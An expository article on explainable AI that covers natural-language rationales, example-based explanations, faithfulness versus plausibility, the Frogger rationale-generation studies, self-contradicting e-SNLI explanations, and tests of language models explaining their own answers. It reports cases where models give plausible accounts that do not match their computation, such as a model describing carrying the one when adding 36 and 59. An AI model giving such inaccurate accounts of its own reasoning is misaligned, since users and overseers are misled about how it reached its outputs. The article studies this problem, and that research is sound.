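# Natural-language rationales and example-based explanations of machine learning models: what they give users and what users cannot change

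## What an explanation can show and what a user can change

Explainable artificial intelligence research tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Its methods range from charts of the factors that weighed most in a decision to simplified copies of an entire system. Two of them can be understood without technical training. A natural-language rationale, or rationale, is a sentence or passage that gives reasons for an output. An example-based explanation shows cases similar to the one just decided, usually from the data the system learned from. Both appeal to people largely because they look like the reasons people give each other. That resemblance does not establish how much they convey about the system, or whether a person who disagrees with one can do anything about it.

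Machine learning models are programs that get their behaviour from examples instead of from instructions a programmer wrote. For loan decisions, the examples, called the training data, might be several thousand past applications with their outcomes. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called its parameters, until its outputs match most of those outcomes. The parameters then usually stay fixed, and the model labels each new application "approve" or "refuse". On a plot of all possible applications by income and missed payments, the decision boundary is the line that separates approvals from refusals. The model's logical structure is the set of conditions, thresholds and steps that determine where that line falls. A small model's structure fits on an index card, but a neural network can combine millions of input features in ways that no person can trace.

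### A sentence or a similar case

In *Rationalization for Explainable NLP*, a survey of work on language systems, Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) distinguish rationales that a system extracts from its input, such as a few telling phrases from a review, from rationales that it writes itself. In one example of the second kind, a question describes people getting ready for a long hike and asks where one of them put his food (recycling center, house or backpack). The rationale reads "a backpack is used to carry food and supplies". This is a good reason to choose the backpack, but it is a statement about backpacks and leaves open whether the model reasoned this way. Each rationale also covers only one output.

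In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) illustrate example-based explanations with an imaginary session in which an image classifier labels a photograph "fish". The user suspects that the classifier relied on the background and asks for the training images that most influenced the label. These images contain sea anemones but also clownfish, so the user still cannot tell which of the two the classifier relied on.

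A common way to find similar cases is to pick the nearest neighbours, the stored cases closest to the present one by a chosen measure of distance. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, point out that distances between raw inputs reveal more about the data than about the model, which is why many methods measure distance between the model's internal representations instead. Even then, the viewer sees only the cases. If two objects are both red and round, a person may think the colour mattered when the model responded to the shape. User studies have generally found similar cases more convincing than other explanations, but the use of similar cases in decisions about people is disputed.

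### Convincing, true and complete

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the output. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned against confusing the two and illustrated how easily this happens with an imaginary system that explains its answers by highlighting words in a text. The system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Better results with an explanation therefore do not prove that it is faithful.

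Composed rationales have this problem from the start. If developers train a text generator to imitate explanations that people wrote, they train it to be plausible, which does not guarantee faithfulness. Gurrapu and colleagues write that a reader can learn the model's decision process from the rationale, but generated text may not describe that process accurately. The difference between plausibility and faithfulness matters most to someone like a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending together with its rationale. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that the recipient wants to understand the decision process, and that being persuaded the decision is right does not serve that aim.

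Nobody can judge an explanation's faithfulness just by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also expect every explanation to lose something because it simplifies, so they propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls measuring that degree an open problem, since researchers must rely on indirect tests whose results can vary across tasks and models.

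In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) use two terms from formal logic to describe how faithful an explanation is. An explanation is sound to the extent that each part of it is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system ("the whole truth"). Their test system recommended songs by combining the predictions of 100 decision trees, which are branching sequences of yes-or-no questions. Describing the system as if it had one tree made the explanation less sound, and showing only some of the 15 listeners whose tastes it had used made it less complete. The researchers expected the most sound and complete explanation to overwhelm people, but participants who received it earned three of the four best scores for understanding the system. This result is only suggestive because the study had 17 participants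 split into four groups.

A more practical measure is simulatability, which is how well someone who has seen the explanation can predict the model's output on other inputs. Many outputs are easy to guess, so these predictions need to be compared with predictions made without the explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked participants to predict a language model's answers to altered versions of a question, first without its explanation and then with it, and found that the explanations improved their predictions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar comparison on odd behaviour and mistakes in open-ended tasks, with AI models as the predictors, and found no gain from the ordinary explanations of two language models. A simulatability score therefore applies only to the model, task and test questions used to measure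 it.

### One refusal, two rules

Even a true explanation may not help someone much in predicting a model's decisions. Suppose, for example, that a lender's model follows one of two rules, and the applicant does not know which.

- Rule A approves an income of 50 thousand or more, or of 30 thousand or more with no missed payments.
- Rule B approves an income of 40 thousand or more and ignores missed payments.

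A lender refuses an applicant with an income of 28 thousand and no missed payments. The rationale is "your income is too low". The example-based explanation is an earlier applicant with an income of 27 thousand and no missed payments, whom the lender also refused.

| Income (thousands) | Missed payments | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 (the applicant) | none | refuse | refuse |
| 27 (the similar case) | none | refuse | refuse |
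| 35 | none | approve | refuse |
| 45 | one | refuse | approve |

Both explanations fit both rules. The rationale is sound under either, because more income would have changed the outcome. But someone who has read both explanations can only guess what happens to an applicant with an income of 35 thousand and no missed payments. A plain income threshold anywhere above 28 thousand would fit too, so neither the sentence nor the case is enough to determine the rule.

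*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this kind of reasoning. It starts with the set *F* of all the rules a user considers possible. The output for one input *x* narrows *F* to *F*-predict, the rules that give that output for *x*. The explanation narrows it further to *F*-explain, the rules for which the same explanation would also be valid. The paper defines an explanation as informative if *F*-explain allows fewer patterns of output than *F*-predict on some random sample of other inputs. In the loan example, *F* contains A and B. Both remain possible after the refusal, and still do after the rationale or the similar case, so neither explanation is informative.

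Their theorems concern tabular data and four standard technical methods, including the counterfactual explanation, which presents an input that gets a different output. If the model may be arbitrarily complex (a decision tree of unlimited depth, for instance), a counterfactual found by ordinary search is uninformative. So is any finite number of them, because a complex enough model can match each one in a tiny region around it and give any output elsewhere. The theorems do not cover similar cases, but the argument extends to them easily, because a similar case with its outcome also fixes the output at only one more point.

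Knowing that the rule is simple can help the user. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) describes the extreme case, in which the learner already assumes a flat boundary and places it by a standard method, so two well-chosen examples are enough to teach it. A guarantee about how the lender picked the case can also help. If the applicant learns that the case she was shown is the *nearest* approved application, she knows that the lender would refuse every nearer one, and Günther and colleagues prove that such a counterfactual is informative even for complex models. The nearest approval is at 30 thousand under Rule A and 40 thousand under Rule B, so she could tell the two rules apart, but she could not tell Rule A from a plain threshold of 30 thousand. Günther and colleagues note that, in practice, search methods do not guarantee that the case they return is the nearest.

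People rarely notice what an explanation leaves open. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 participants four kinds of faithful explanation for simple medical prediction models. For each kind, participants judged one statement that the explanation settled and one that it did not, for which the correct answer was "cannot infer". With a chart of how two measurements affected the prediction, 85 percent judged the settled statement correctly. For the unsettled statements, at most 39 percent answered correctly with any kind of explanation. For two of the four kinds, participants who read too much into the explanation were significantly more confident than those who answered "cannot infer". The study tested charts, model diagrams and counterfactuals, not natural-language rationales, but a rationale such as "your income is too low" can be misread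 in the same way.

### From asking to changing

A user who is not satisfied can do several things, and they differ in how far they reach into the system.

The mildest response a user can make to an explanation is to ask a further question. Weld and Bansal's examples include asking why the model didn't predict the other outcome, asking about women over 50 in particular, and asking which training examples mattered most. The answer is another explanation, which has the same limits.

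In a what-if query, the user changes the input and runs the same model again. Entering 35 thousand with no missed payments is enough to tell Rule A from Rule B, which neither explanation could do. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed a related service that would tell people subject to automated decisions, on request, what would have had to differ for the decision to change. Each what-if query gives evidence about the decision boundary at one point but does not change the boundary.

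A one-off change corrects only the current output. Suppose the lender typed 28 thousand when the payslip showed 48 thousand. With the right figure, both rules lead to approval. The computation is the same as in a what-if query, but the lender acts on the result. A loan officer who overrules the model for one applicant also makes a one-off change, because the same rule still applies to the next applicant with an income of 28 thousand.

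A lasting change also affects later outputs for other inputs. If the lender moves from Rule B to Rule A, every future applicant with 35 thousand and no missed payments gets a loan. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, call a system "correctable" if people can adapt it in this targeted way. They call it "interactive" if people can adapt it or only explore it, so a company can truthfully advertise interactive explanations for a product that users cannot correct.

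In an ordinary system, correcting the explanation does not change the decision. Suppose the applicant could cross out "your income is too low" and write "your income is sufficient, given your clean payment record". The model computes its output from the application and its parameters, then generates the rationale, and no later computation takes that rationale as input. Hiding the similar case has no effect either, because it changes only the display and not the parameters. Even deleting that case from the training data does not change a model with fixed parameters until someone trains it again.

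A user's edit to an explanation changes the model's output only if some mechanism applies it. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) surveys the available methods. Developers can turn the correction into new or relabelled training data, or train the model further with an added penalty for relying on the wrong factor. They can also overwrite parameters directly, or add a step after the model that adjusts its output, as some systems with user-edited rules do.

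Each route also needs a way to translate the user's edit into a change to the model. Many changes fit one edited sentence, just as many rules fit the original. In the loan example, the applicant's new sentence could mean that the threshold should drop to 28 thousand for everyone with a clean record, or to 20 thousand, or that this one refusal was a mistake. Weld and Bansal doubt that anyone will find a general method for translating edits to a simplified explanation back into an arbitrary complex model, because the simplification cannot be reversed, but they expect solutions for particular kinds of model.

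*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) presents EluciDebug, an email sorter that explains each decision by displaying the words that counted for each folder, sized by their influence. Users can add words, remove them, or change their importance, and the system recomputes its predictions. This works because the display shows the quantities the model calculates with, so users change the model when they edit the explanation. Participants who used EluciDebug understood it 52 percent better than those with a conventional system understood theirs, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. However, the approach limits the system to a simple model that adds up evidence word by word.

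### Why users want this power and operators withhold it

The most serious motive for changing a model is finding that it relies on a wrong reason. Weld and Bansal describe a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and had learned that asthma *lowers* the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the hospital data, probably because they received quick and aggressive treatment. For an asthmatic who had not received that care, the predicted risk could be dangerously low. The model was readable, so an expert could find the asthma term and set it to zero. Overruling a single prediction would have left the error in place for later patients.

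Users may also know things that the data do not contain, or work to a policy that has changed since training. Kulesza and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, who wants messages from her colleague Bob sorted into "sports" if they mention hockey and into "project" if they concern their joint work. She could state this rule today, but the system would need weeks or months of Bob's mail to learn it, and by then the season may be over or the project different. Relabelling a single message is a poor substitute for stating the rule, since the system may learn to sort by sender instead of by hockey. Users who have no direct way to correct a system may stop reading its explanations. The 2013 study of the song recommender cites earlier work in which users with no direct control over a system had very little interest in its explanations.

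Operators also have a reason to refuse corrections, which can make a model worse. Kulesza and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend that users be able to undo every change easily. Teso and colleagues warn that feedback from people who do not understand the model can damage its quality. Someone who makes a bad correction to a personal mail sorter suffers from it and can reverse it. A refused loan applicant, however, has an interest in a lower threshold whether or not she can repay, and a lasting change would affect every later applicant and the lender's losses. A lender can reasonably let her run what-if queries and correct her own record without letting her change the rule itself.

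## A game agent that gives human-sounding reasons for its moves

In the loan example, "your income is too low" was true of the lender's model, but some designers of rationales do not require this. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, introduced the term "AI rationalization" for explaining what a machine does "as if a human had performed the behavior". They stated that such an explanation need not reflect how the machine decided, though it should give some insight into what the machine is doing. They tested the idea on a program that plays *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river, jumping from log to log.

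People often lack conscious access to the reasons for their own behaviour. When pressed, they make up something plausible, and listeners accept it as a glimpse into the speaker's mind. Ehsan and his co-authors drew on this to propose that machines could communicate in the same way. Two years later, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), by Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, replaced the term "rationalization" with "rationale generation", partly because the older word suggests making excuses. The paper kept the disclaimer that the rationales do "not necessarily reveal the true decision making process of an agent".

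### Where the move comes from and where the sentence comes from

The agent (the program that chooses the frog's moves) learned the game through tabular Q-learning. It keeps a table of Q-values, which estimate how much future reward each action will bring in each situation, and training improves these estimates by trial and error. After training, the agent looks up its situation and takes the action with the highest Q-value. A literal explanation of any move would be that it had the highest Q-value, but most people would learn nothing from that.

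A program separate from the game agent writes the sentences, whereas a language model that explains its own answers produces both. To train the program, Ehsan and colleagues recruited 60 people online to play a modified Frogger and explain their moves aloud. After each move, the game paused for ten seconds and a microphone switched on to record the explanation. Software transcribed it, and the player could correct the text immediately or in a final review with replays. This produced more than 2,000 moves, each paired with the state of the game and the player's reason.

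The program that learned from these pairs is an encoder-decoder network, a design common in machine translation. The encoder turns a sequence of symbols into numbers. The decoder turns those numbers into a sentence, word by word, giving more weight to the parts of the input that matter most for each word. The input is the game board written out as a row of symbols, followed by the frog's position, its latest move and the number of lives left. *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents*, a workshop paper on the same system by Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, gives the input length as 261 symbols and the output vocabulary as 1,104 words.

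That input does not include the Q-values, so two agents that make the same move on the same board get the same rationale, even if their tables have nothing else in common. The workshop paper presents this as a strength because the method works however the agent makes decisions and does not change the agent. But it also means that the rationale adds no information about this particular agent beyond the move itself, which makes it uninformative in Günther and colleagues' sense.

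The accuracy figures from 2017 need the same caution. For that first version, the researchers collected 225 pairs of moves and reasons from 12 players and used them to build a grammar, which generated artificial explanations for training and testing. The network's sentences matched the correct grammar rule 69 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the map, while always choosing the most common rule scored about 20 percent at best. However, the "correct" rule was based on what a person would say in that situation, so it would have been the same for an agent with a different strategy.

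### Two reasons for one move

The 2019 system came in two versions, which differed in how much of the board the explanation generator received. The researchers had found that a Q-learning agent plays Frogger well with only a limited window on the board, so they gave the "focused-view" generator a similar window of 7 by 7 squares, centred on the frog. The "complete-view" generator received the whole board. During its training, the researchers blanked out each square with a 20 percent chance to keep the network from learning coincidental patterns.

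For the same step to the right, the focused-view rationale begins "I had cars to the left and in front of me". The complete-view one begins "I moved right to be more centered" and adds that this leaves more time to react to a car from either side. A player could sensibly give either reason, but they suggest different behaviour on an empty road, where a frog that prefers the centre would still have a reason to move and a frog that avoids cars would not. Nothing in the system determines which reason, if either, fits the agent.

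Some of the generated rationales show traces of the transcribed speech used to train the network. One complete-view rationale for a jump off a log includes the phrase "make sure that the laws are aligned". The transcription software presumably rendered "logs" as "laws", and the network learned the error.

### What the viewers rated

In the 2017 paper, 53 people watched three robots cross a disguised Frogger board to fetch food. The robots behaved identically, but one gave generated reasons for its moves, one only announced them ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers. Participants ranked the robot that gave reasons highest for satisfaction. One participant wrote that it "felt like a friend rather than a robot", and another wrote that its explanations let them "get into" its mind.

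In the first of the two 2019 studies, 128 participants each watched five videos of single moves. Every move came with three rationales: one generated by the network, one that three researchers had agreed was the best human reason for that move, and one picked at random from the players' comments. Participants rated each rationale on how much confidence it gave them in the character, how human it looked, how well it justified the move, and how much it helped them understand why the agent acted that way. The generated rationales scored higher than the random ones on all four scales but lower than the best human ones. The researchers acknowledge that the random comments were a weak baseline, because a comment about logs makes no sense when the character is on the road.

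The free-text answers suggest what the raters meant by "understanding". One participant asked, "Are these the same reasons I would [give] for this action?", and rationales that people could relate to scored higher on this scale. By that standard, a rationale does well if it matches the viewer's own thinking, regardless of what the agent computed.

In the second study, 65 other people compared the two versions directly and clearly preferred the complete-view rationales.

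| Question | Complete-view | Focused-view |
|---|---|---|
| Which gives more confidence in the agent? | 48 | 15 |
| Which would you want from a robot that had made a mistake? | 46 | 17 |
| Which would you want from a robot that had done something unexpected? | 45 | 18 |

Participants liked the rationales' detail and the impression that the agent was planning ahead. Several wanted to use the rationales for diagnosis, and one expected to be able to "fix a problem within that reasoning" after a failure.

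Ehsan and colleagues took the five moves from human players, not from a machine, and ran them through the network to get the rationales. The ratings therefore measure plausibility, as the first study intended, but not faithfulness to a machine's decision, because no machine had made one. The studies did not measure simulatability either, since nobody had to predict a next move. The preference for the complete view is also hard to apply to the agent. Human players see the whole board, so the broader reasons may suit their moves well. But an agent with a 7-by-7 window has less information, so the rationales people preferred could mention a log it knew nothing about.

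### The case for rationales

Ehsan and colleagues give three arguments for explaining machines with rationales. People without technical training understand rationales immediately. Human-like communication may also increase rapport, confidence and willingness to use the system. Finally, rationales can be generated fast enough for people and machines to work together in real time, though Ehsan and colleagues say this speed sacrifices some accuracy. They recommend adding other methods when someone needs a deeper explanation.

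How useful a believable reason is depends on the setting. The workshop paper is about computer-controlled teammates in video games, whose unexpected behaviour can frustrate players, and a believable reason may be all those players want. The 2017 paper mentions a non-expert who works with a search-and-rescue robot and wants to know why it failed. For that person, a believable but wrong reason could be worse than no reason.

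The comparison with human rationalization is also weaker than it looks. A person who makes up a reason shares most of the listener's fears and goals, and will often act consistently with that reason afterwards. The Frogger agent's rationales are learned from other players' sentences and do not influence its later moves. A rationale may still be right, because a car in the next square is dangerous for any competent player and the Q-values will reflect that. But the 2017 paper notes that standard learning methods do not learn to play Frogger as people do. Human reasons are least reliable for moves a person would be unlikely to make, which are also the moves users are most likely to ask about.

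### Seeing a mind behind the sentence

The main objection to rationales is that they encourage people to attribute human thinking to the agent. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues argue in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) that people make sense of a non-human actor by imagining what they would have done in its place. Viewers in a 1944 experiment even attributed human-like behaviour to simple moving shapes. People fill gaps in an explanation with assumptions based on how humans think, and natural language may reinforce this habit.

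One of their examples is an image classifier that labels a cat a carnivore, with the rationale "because it has whiskers". A reader will assume that the whiskers in the picture led to the label, but the model may have mistaken blades of grass for whiskers. The rationale also does not show which change to the picture would have changed the label. The Frogger rationale "to avoid the cars" has the same gaps. It does not identify which car mattered, or show whether the frog would have stayed put if that car had been two squares further away.

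Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful if the user's understanding of the system holds up under further observation. They regard faithfulness as useful for this but not strictly necessary. Their remedy for misunderstandings is to let people question the system and test their assumptions. The Frogger viewers could not do this, so a mistaken understanding of the agent would have gone uncorrected.

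Replacing the words with true numbers does not solve the problem. In a later study by Ehsan's group, one of three robots showed its Q-values, without labels, to people with and without training in AI. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) reports that both groups put unwarranted faith in the numbers. Some trained participants felt that mathematics had "an aura of intelligence", and some untrained ones thought the robot was intelligent because they could not understand it. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024), the full account of the experiment, warns that explanations designed in good faith can lead to over-trust and that others could exploit this deliberately. The numbers would also have been little help in finding a fault, because a Q-value ranks an action without showing why it ranks there.

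### Rejecting a reason

A viewer who reads that there were cars to the left, but sees none, has no way to reject the reason in the 2019 system. The first limitation its designers list is that users "cannot contest a rationale" or ask for a different kind of explanation. They left these options out on purpose to keep the first version simple, and suggested that a later one could let users reject a reason or request another.

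As with the loan applicant's edited sentence, that would change the explanation but not the agent's next move, which would still come from the Q-table. Retraining the generator on corrected reasons would only teach it to describe the same moves differently. To change the agent's policy, the rule that assigns a move to each situation, a developer would have to alter the rewards and retrain the agent, or overwrite the Q-values.

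The participant who hoped to fix a problem "within that reasoning" was therefore mistaken in thinking the explanation would allow it. According to the 2017 paper, an operator can respond to a failure by trying again, giving the agent more training or reporting a bug to the manufacturer. None of these fixes the agent through its explanation, and a bug report based on an invented reason could lead the developer to look for the wrong fault.

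### Language models as explainers

Language models can produce a fluent reason from a description of the game, so researchers no longer need to collect thousands of players' comments. Producing a faithful reason is harder. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) trained three agents to play Crafter, a game of survival and tool-making. They rewarded one for progress towards diamonds and another for hoarding items, and penalized the third for attacking monsters. A language model that explained these agents from general knowledge of the game scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency but 0.14 for faithfulness.

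The Frogger studies had no test like their faithfulness score. A language model derives five predictions from each explanation, of the form "if this changed in the situation, the agent would do that". The researchers then make each change, run the agent, and count how many predictions come true. The test can expose a reason that would suit any good player, because two of these agents may make the same move in the same situation while following different rules.

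Kim and colleagues also built a system that checks its explanations before the user reads them. It splits a draft into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones on the agent. For example, to test the claim that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it prioritized gathering iron, the system can remove the iron and run the agent again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, the system drops or rewrites the claim. This raised faithfulness to 0.46, against 0.20 for the best rival method. Having the language model reconsider its draft without running the agent gave only 0.18, so the improvement came from the tests. Still, more than half of the predictions failed, and the study had no human participants.

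Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, use another method to base explanations on the agent's behavior. They train a decision tree to imitate the agent, extract the branch that leads to the current move, and have a language model put that branch into words. They tested this on simulated rescue teams in which an "engineer" either cleared rubble as soon as it found any or explored every room first. Some moves fit both strategies. When an exploring agent made such a move, GPT-4 named the right strategy in 90 percent of cases if it had the branch. Without the branch, it always wrongly assumed that the agent was following the rubble-clearing strategy. The sample was small (20 cases), but one would expect this error from an explainer that supplies the obvious human reason.

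The 29 participants in their user study predicted the agent's next move better with these explanations than with none, and about as well as with a human expert's. They did far worse with explanations that the language model had based on a sample of the agent's past moves, yet they liked those about equally well. In interviews, some admitted that such an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy, but they still had not rated it lower. This is a reason to give little weight to the Frogger viewers' preferences. Participants also failed to spot invented details reliably. Zhang and colleagues offer no guarantee that the explanation describes the agent's actual decision process, because the branch comes from the imitation of the agent rather than the agent itself.

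Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, use reinforcement learning to train the model that generates explanations. They report that its explanations help readers predict an agent's true decisions more accurately than those from competing training methods.

Users can now also ask questions. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of the rescue system in which ten participants could ask the language model follow-up questions, including what would happen if the situation were different. They found this helpful mainly when the agent had done something they did not expect. However, the model replied with further rationales, without running the agent as a strict what-if query requires.

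*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulates alternatives to the decisions of an agent that controls the pumps in a system of four connected water tanks. A user can ask in plain language why the agent did not act differently, or how a more "conservative" controller would have behaved. The user can also propose a new rule, such as a pump that is either fully on or off, and language models write the program, simulate it and compare the results with the agent's. The user learns how the alternative would affect the water levels, but the trained agent's policy does not change.

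## Language models that explain their own answers

The program that wrote the Frogger rationales had no access to the agent's Q-values. But when a language model explains its own answer, the same network produces both the answer and the explanation, so the explanation could draw on whatever led to the answer. Researchers first tested this idea on small networks built for a single task, and some of the problems they found also affect far more capable models.

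### Learning reasons from people

In 2018 Oana-Maria Camburu and three co-authors released e-SNLI, a dataset for teaching networks to give reasons. It builds on SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs for a task called natural language inference. Given a premise and a hypothesis, the network labels the pair "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" if the premise leaves it open. For example, the label is "neutral" if the premise is that two doctors are operating on a patient and the hypothesis is that they are operating on a man. To each pair, e-SNLI adds a reason written by a crowd worker, in this case "Not every patient is a man."

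Camburu and her co-authors tried two designs. In the predict-then-explain design, the network chooses a label and then generates an explanation based on that label. In the explain-then-predict design, a first network writes the explanation, and a second network chooses the label from that explanation alone. The first design got about 84 percent of the labels right, as many as a similar network that generated no explanations. But when people checked a sample of its correct answers, only about 35 percent of the explanations were correct. The best version of the second design got about 82 percent of the labels right, and about 64 percent of its explanations were correct.

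Neither design guarantees faithfulness. In predict-then-explain, the label is fixed before the model writes the explanation, and training only makes the explanation plausible. The case for faithfulness is stronger in explain-then-predict, because the explanation determines the label. Someone who rewrote the explanation could change the label for that pair, whereas the loan applicant could not change the decision by crossing out "your income is too low". The rewrite would not affect other pairs, because both networks would stay the same.

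But the sentence explains only the second network's step. It doesn't explain why the first network wrote "Not every patient is a man" instead of "A patient is a man", and that choice largely determines the label. *Make Up Your Mind!* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) points out that the reasons crowd workers wrote largely follow templates specific to each label, such as "Just because X, doesn't mean Y" for neutral pairs. The second network, which chose the right label 97 percent of the time in testing, may simply recognize the template. If so, the first network's choice of template in effect determined the label, and the rest of the sentence had no influence on it.

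### Models that contradict themselves

Camburu and colleagues then searched for inputs that led the explain-then-predict model to generate contradictory explanations. One premise describes a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside" and predicted entailment. For "The guy is outside", it generated "Snowboarding is not done outside" and predicted contradiction.

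The researchers searched for contradictions automatically. They turned an explanation into its opposite, for instance by deleting a "not". A network trained to work backwards then wrote a hypothesis likely to produce the opposite explanation, and the researchers ran the original model on it. Starting from 9,824 test pairs, they found 540 distinct contradictions and estimated that about 443 involved realistic hypotheses, a success rate of under 5 percent. However, the search was crude and counted only exact matches with the target sentence. The researchers also looked for contradictions by hand in three experiments and found none.

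When two explanations contradict each other, at least one explanation was unfaithful or at least one decision was faulty, but the contradiction does not show which. A model might detect a dog in a picture when the question is about animals and miss it when the question is about huskies. "There is a dog" and "there is no dog" would then both be faithful explanations. In the snowboarding case, the model based its label on the explanation, so the false explanation did produce the wrong label. Anyone who had read the first explanation would have expected the model to treat snowboarding as an outdoor sport, and would have been wrong about the next input.

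Better-written explanations can still contradict each other. *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) tested three later models with a faster search that also used antonyms and unrelated nouns. One model stated that a dirt bike is a motorbike when the hypothesis was "A man is on a motorbike", but that it is not when the hypothesis was "The man is riding a motorbike." The search found contradictions for about 13 percent of that model's test pairs. On a second task, people rated the same model's explanations higher than a rival's, but the model contradicted itself about twice as often as the rival did.

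Jang and colleagues also tried to reduce the contradictions by looking up relevant facts in a database of common knowledge (for example, that a dirt bike is a motorcycle) and adding them to the input. Every model then produced fewer contradictions, though the rate for the dirt-bike model fell only from 12.9 to 11.5 percent of test pairs. On average, a fifth of the contradictions that models produced with the added facts were new.

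### How a model adds 36 and 59

Large language models can explain their answers when asked, without a dataset of reasons for each task, because they learn from human writing that includes explanations of almost everything. But a model's explanation can differ greatly from the computation that produced its answer, as a simple sum illustrates.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarizes research in which the company looked inside one of its own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. The researchers broke the model's activations down into "features", each of which responds to a recognizable concept, and traced how the features influenced each other. They found two paths that work in parallel:

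- The first path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate one for "the sum is near 92".
- The second path works out the last digit. One number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and the model has memorized that such a sum ends in 5.

The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together settle the answer.

The researchers had told the model to answer in one word, so it could not write out its steps. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The traced paths contain no carrying step. The researchers confirmed that features in these paths affect the output by testing one in another task, where the model had to work out the year of a journal citation. When they replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted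 year changed from 1995 to 1998.

Anthropic suggests that the mismatch comes from training. The model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it has to learn to do arithmetic without that guidance. The two skills can develop separately, much as the e-SNLI networks could learn to produce explanations like those of crowd workers without learning the reasoning behind them.

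Carrying the one is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but this model did not add them that way. The explanation would still do well in a test of simulatability, because anyone who believed it would correctly predict the model's answer to 47 plus 38. A false account of a model's mechanism can therefore predict its outputs well. This evidence comes from only one sum and one fairly small model, and Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures a fraction of the total computation. Understanding what the method finds takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of a few dozen words. Most researchers who test self-explanations therefore compare them with the model's behaviour on other inputs.

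### Asking for the smallest change

In one such test, researchers ask the model what would have changed its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. A doctor asks what would have to change for it to predict a low risk, and the model replies that a pressure of 110 would have been enough. To check this, the researchers enter the new figure in a fresh conversation, where the model cannot see its earlier answer.

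The researchers gave seven language models three tasks: predicting whether a person earns over $50,000, whether a house costs over $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. Each task used only two to four features with a limited set of values, so there were fewer than 2,000 possible inputs. The researchers ran each model on all of them, so they knew its complete decision boundary and the smallest change that would flip each answer.

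A suggested change is "valid" if it really flips the answer. The researchers scored valid changes by their excess distance:

excess distance = *d*(*x*, *x*′) − *d*(*x*, *x*\*)

Here *x* is the original input, *x*′ is the model's suggestion, and *x*\* is the nearest input that actually gets the other answer. The distance *d* between two inputs is their average difference across all features, with each difference measured as a fraction of that feature's range. Suppose income is the only feature, incomes range from 0 to 100 thousand, and the loan applicant with an income of 28 thousand applies under Rule A. The nearest approval, at 30 thousand, is 0.02 away. If the lender's model suggested 80 thousand, the answer would be valid with an excess distance of 0.50, but the applicant would learn almost nothing about the threshold. If it suggested 29 thousand, the answer would sound more helpful but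 would be false.

The language models made both kinds of mistake. When asked only for a change that would flip the answer, they nearly always gave a valid one, but it was much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 gave a valid change every time, with an average excess distance of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked how a cheaper house could pass $1.5 million, it proposed the largest possible house, with four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46 percent of cases.

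When asked for the *smallest* change, the models often proposed changes too small to alter their predictions. On the income task, the average share of valid answers fell from 97 to 36 percent. No model found the smallest change more than 32 percent of the time on any task.

Mayne and colleagues considered several reasons for this. When they reworded the income question 50 times for one model, 91 percent of its failed suggestions failed under every wording, so unstable answers were not the main reason. Arithmetic was not the main reason either, at least for the stronger models, since o3 always identified the closest of four candidate inputs. The researchers found a more likely reason in the written reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1 70B. In the 30 samples they read, the reasoning compared distances competently but treated the decision boundary as belonging to some other model, and never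 addressed what DeepSeek-R1 70B itself would answer. Explicitly instructing the model to predict its own answers raised its share of valid suggestions only from 21 to 23 percent. The researchers point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting its own behaviour in another conversation.

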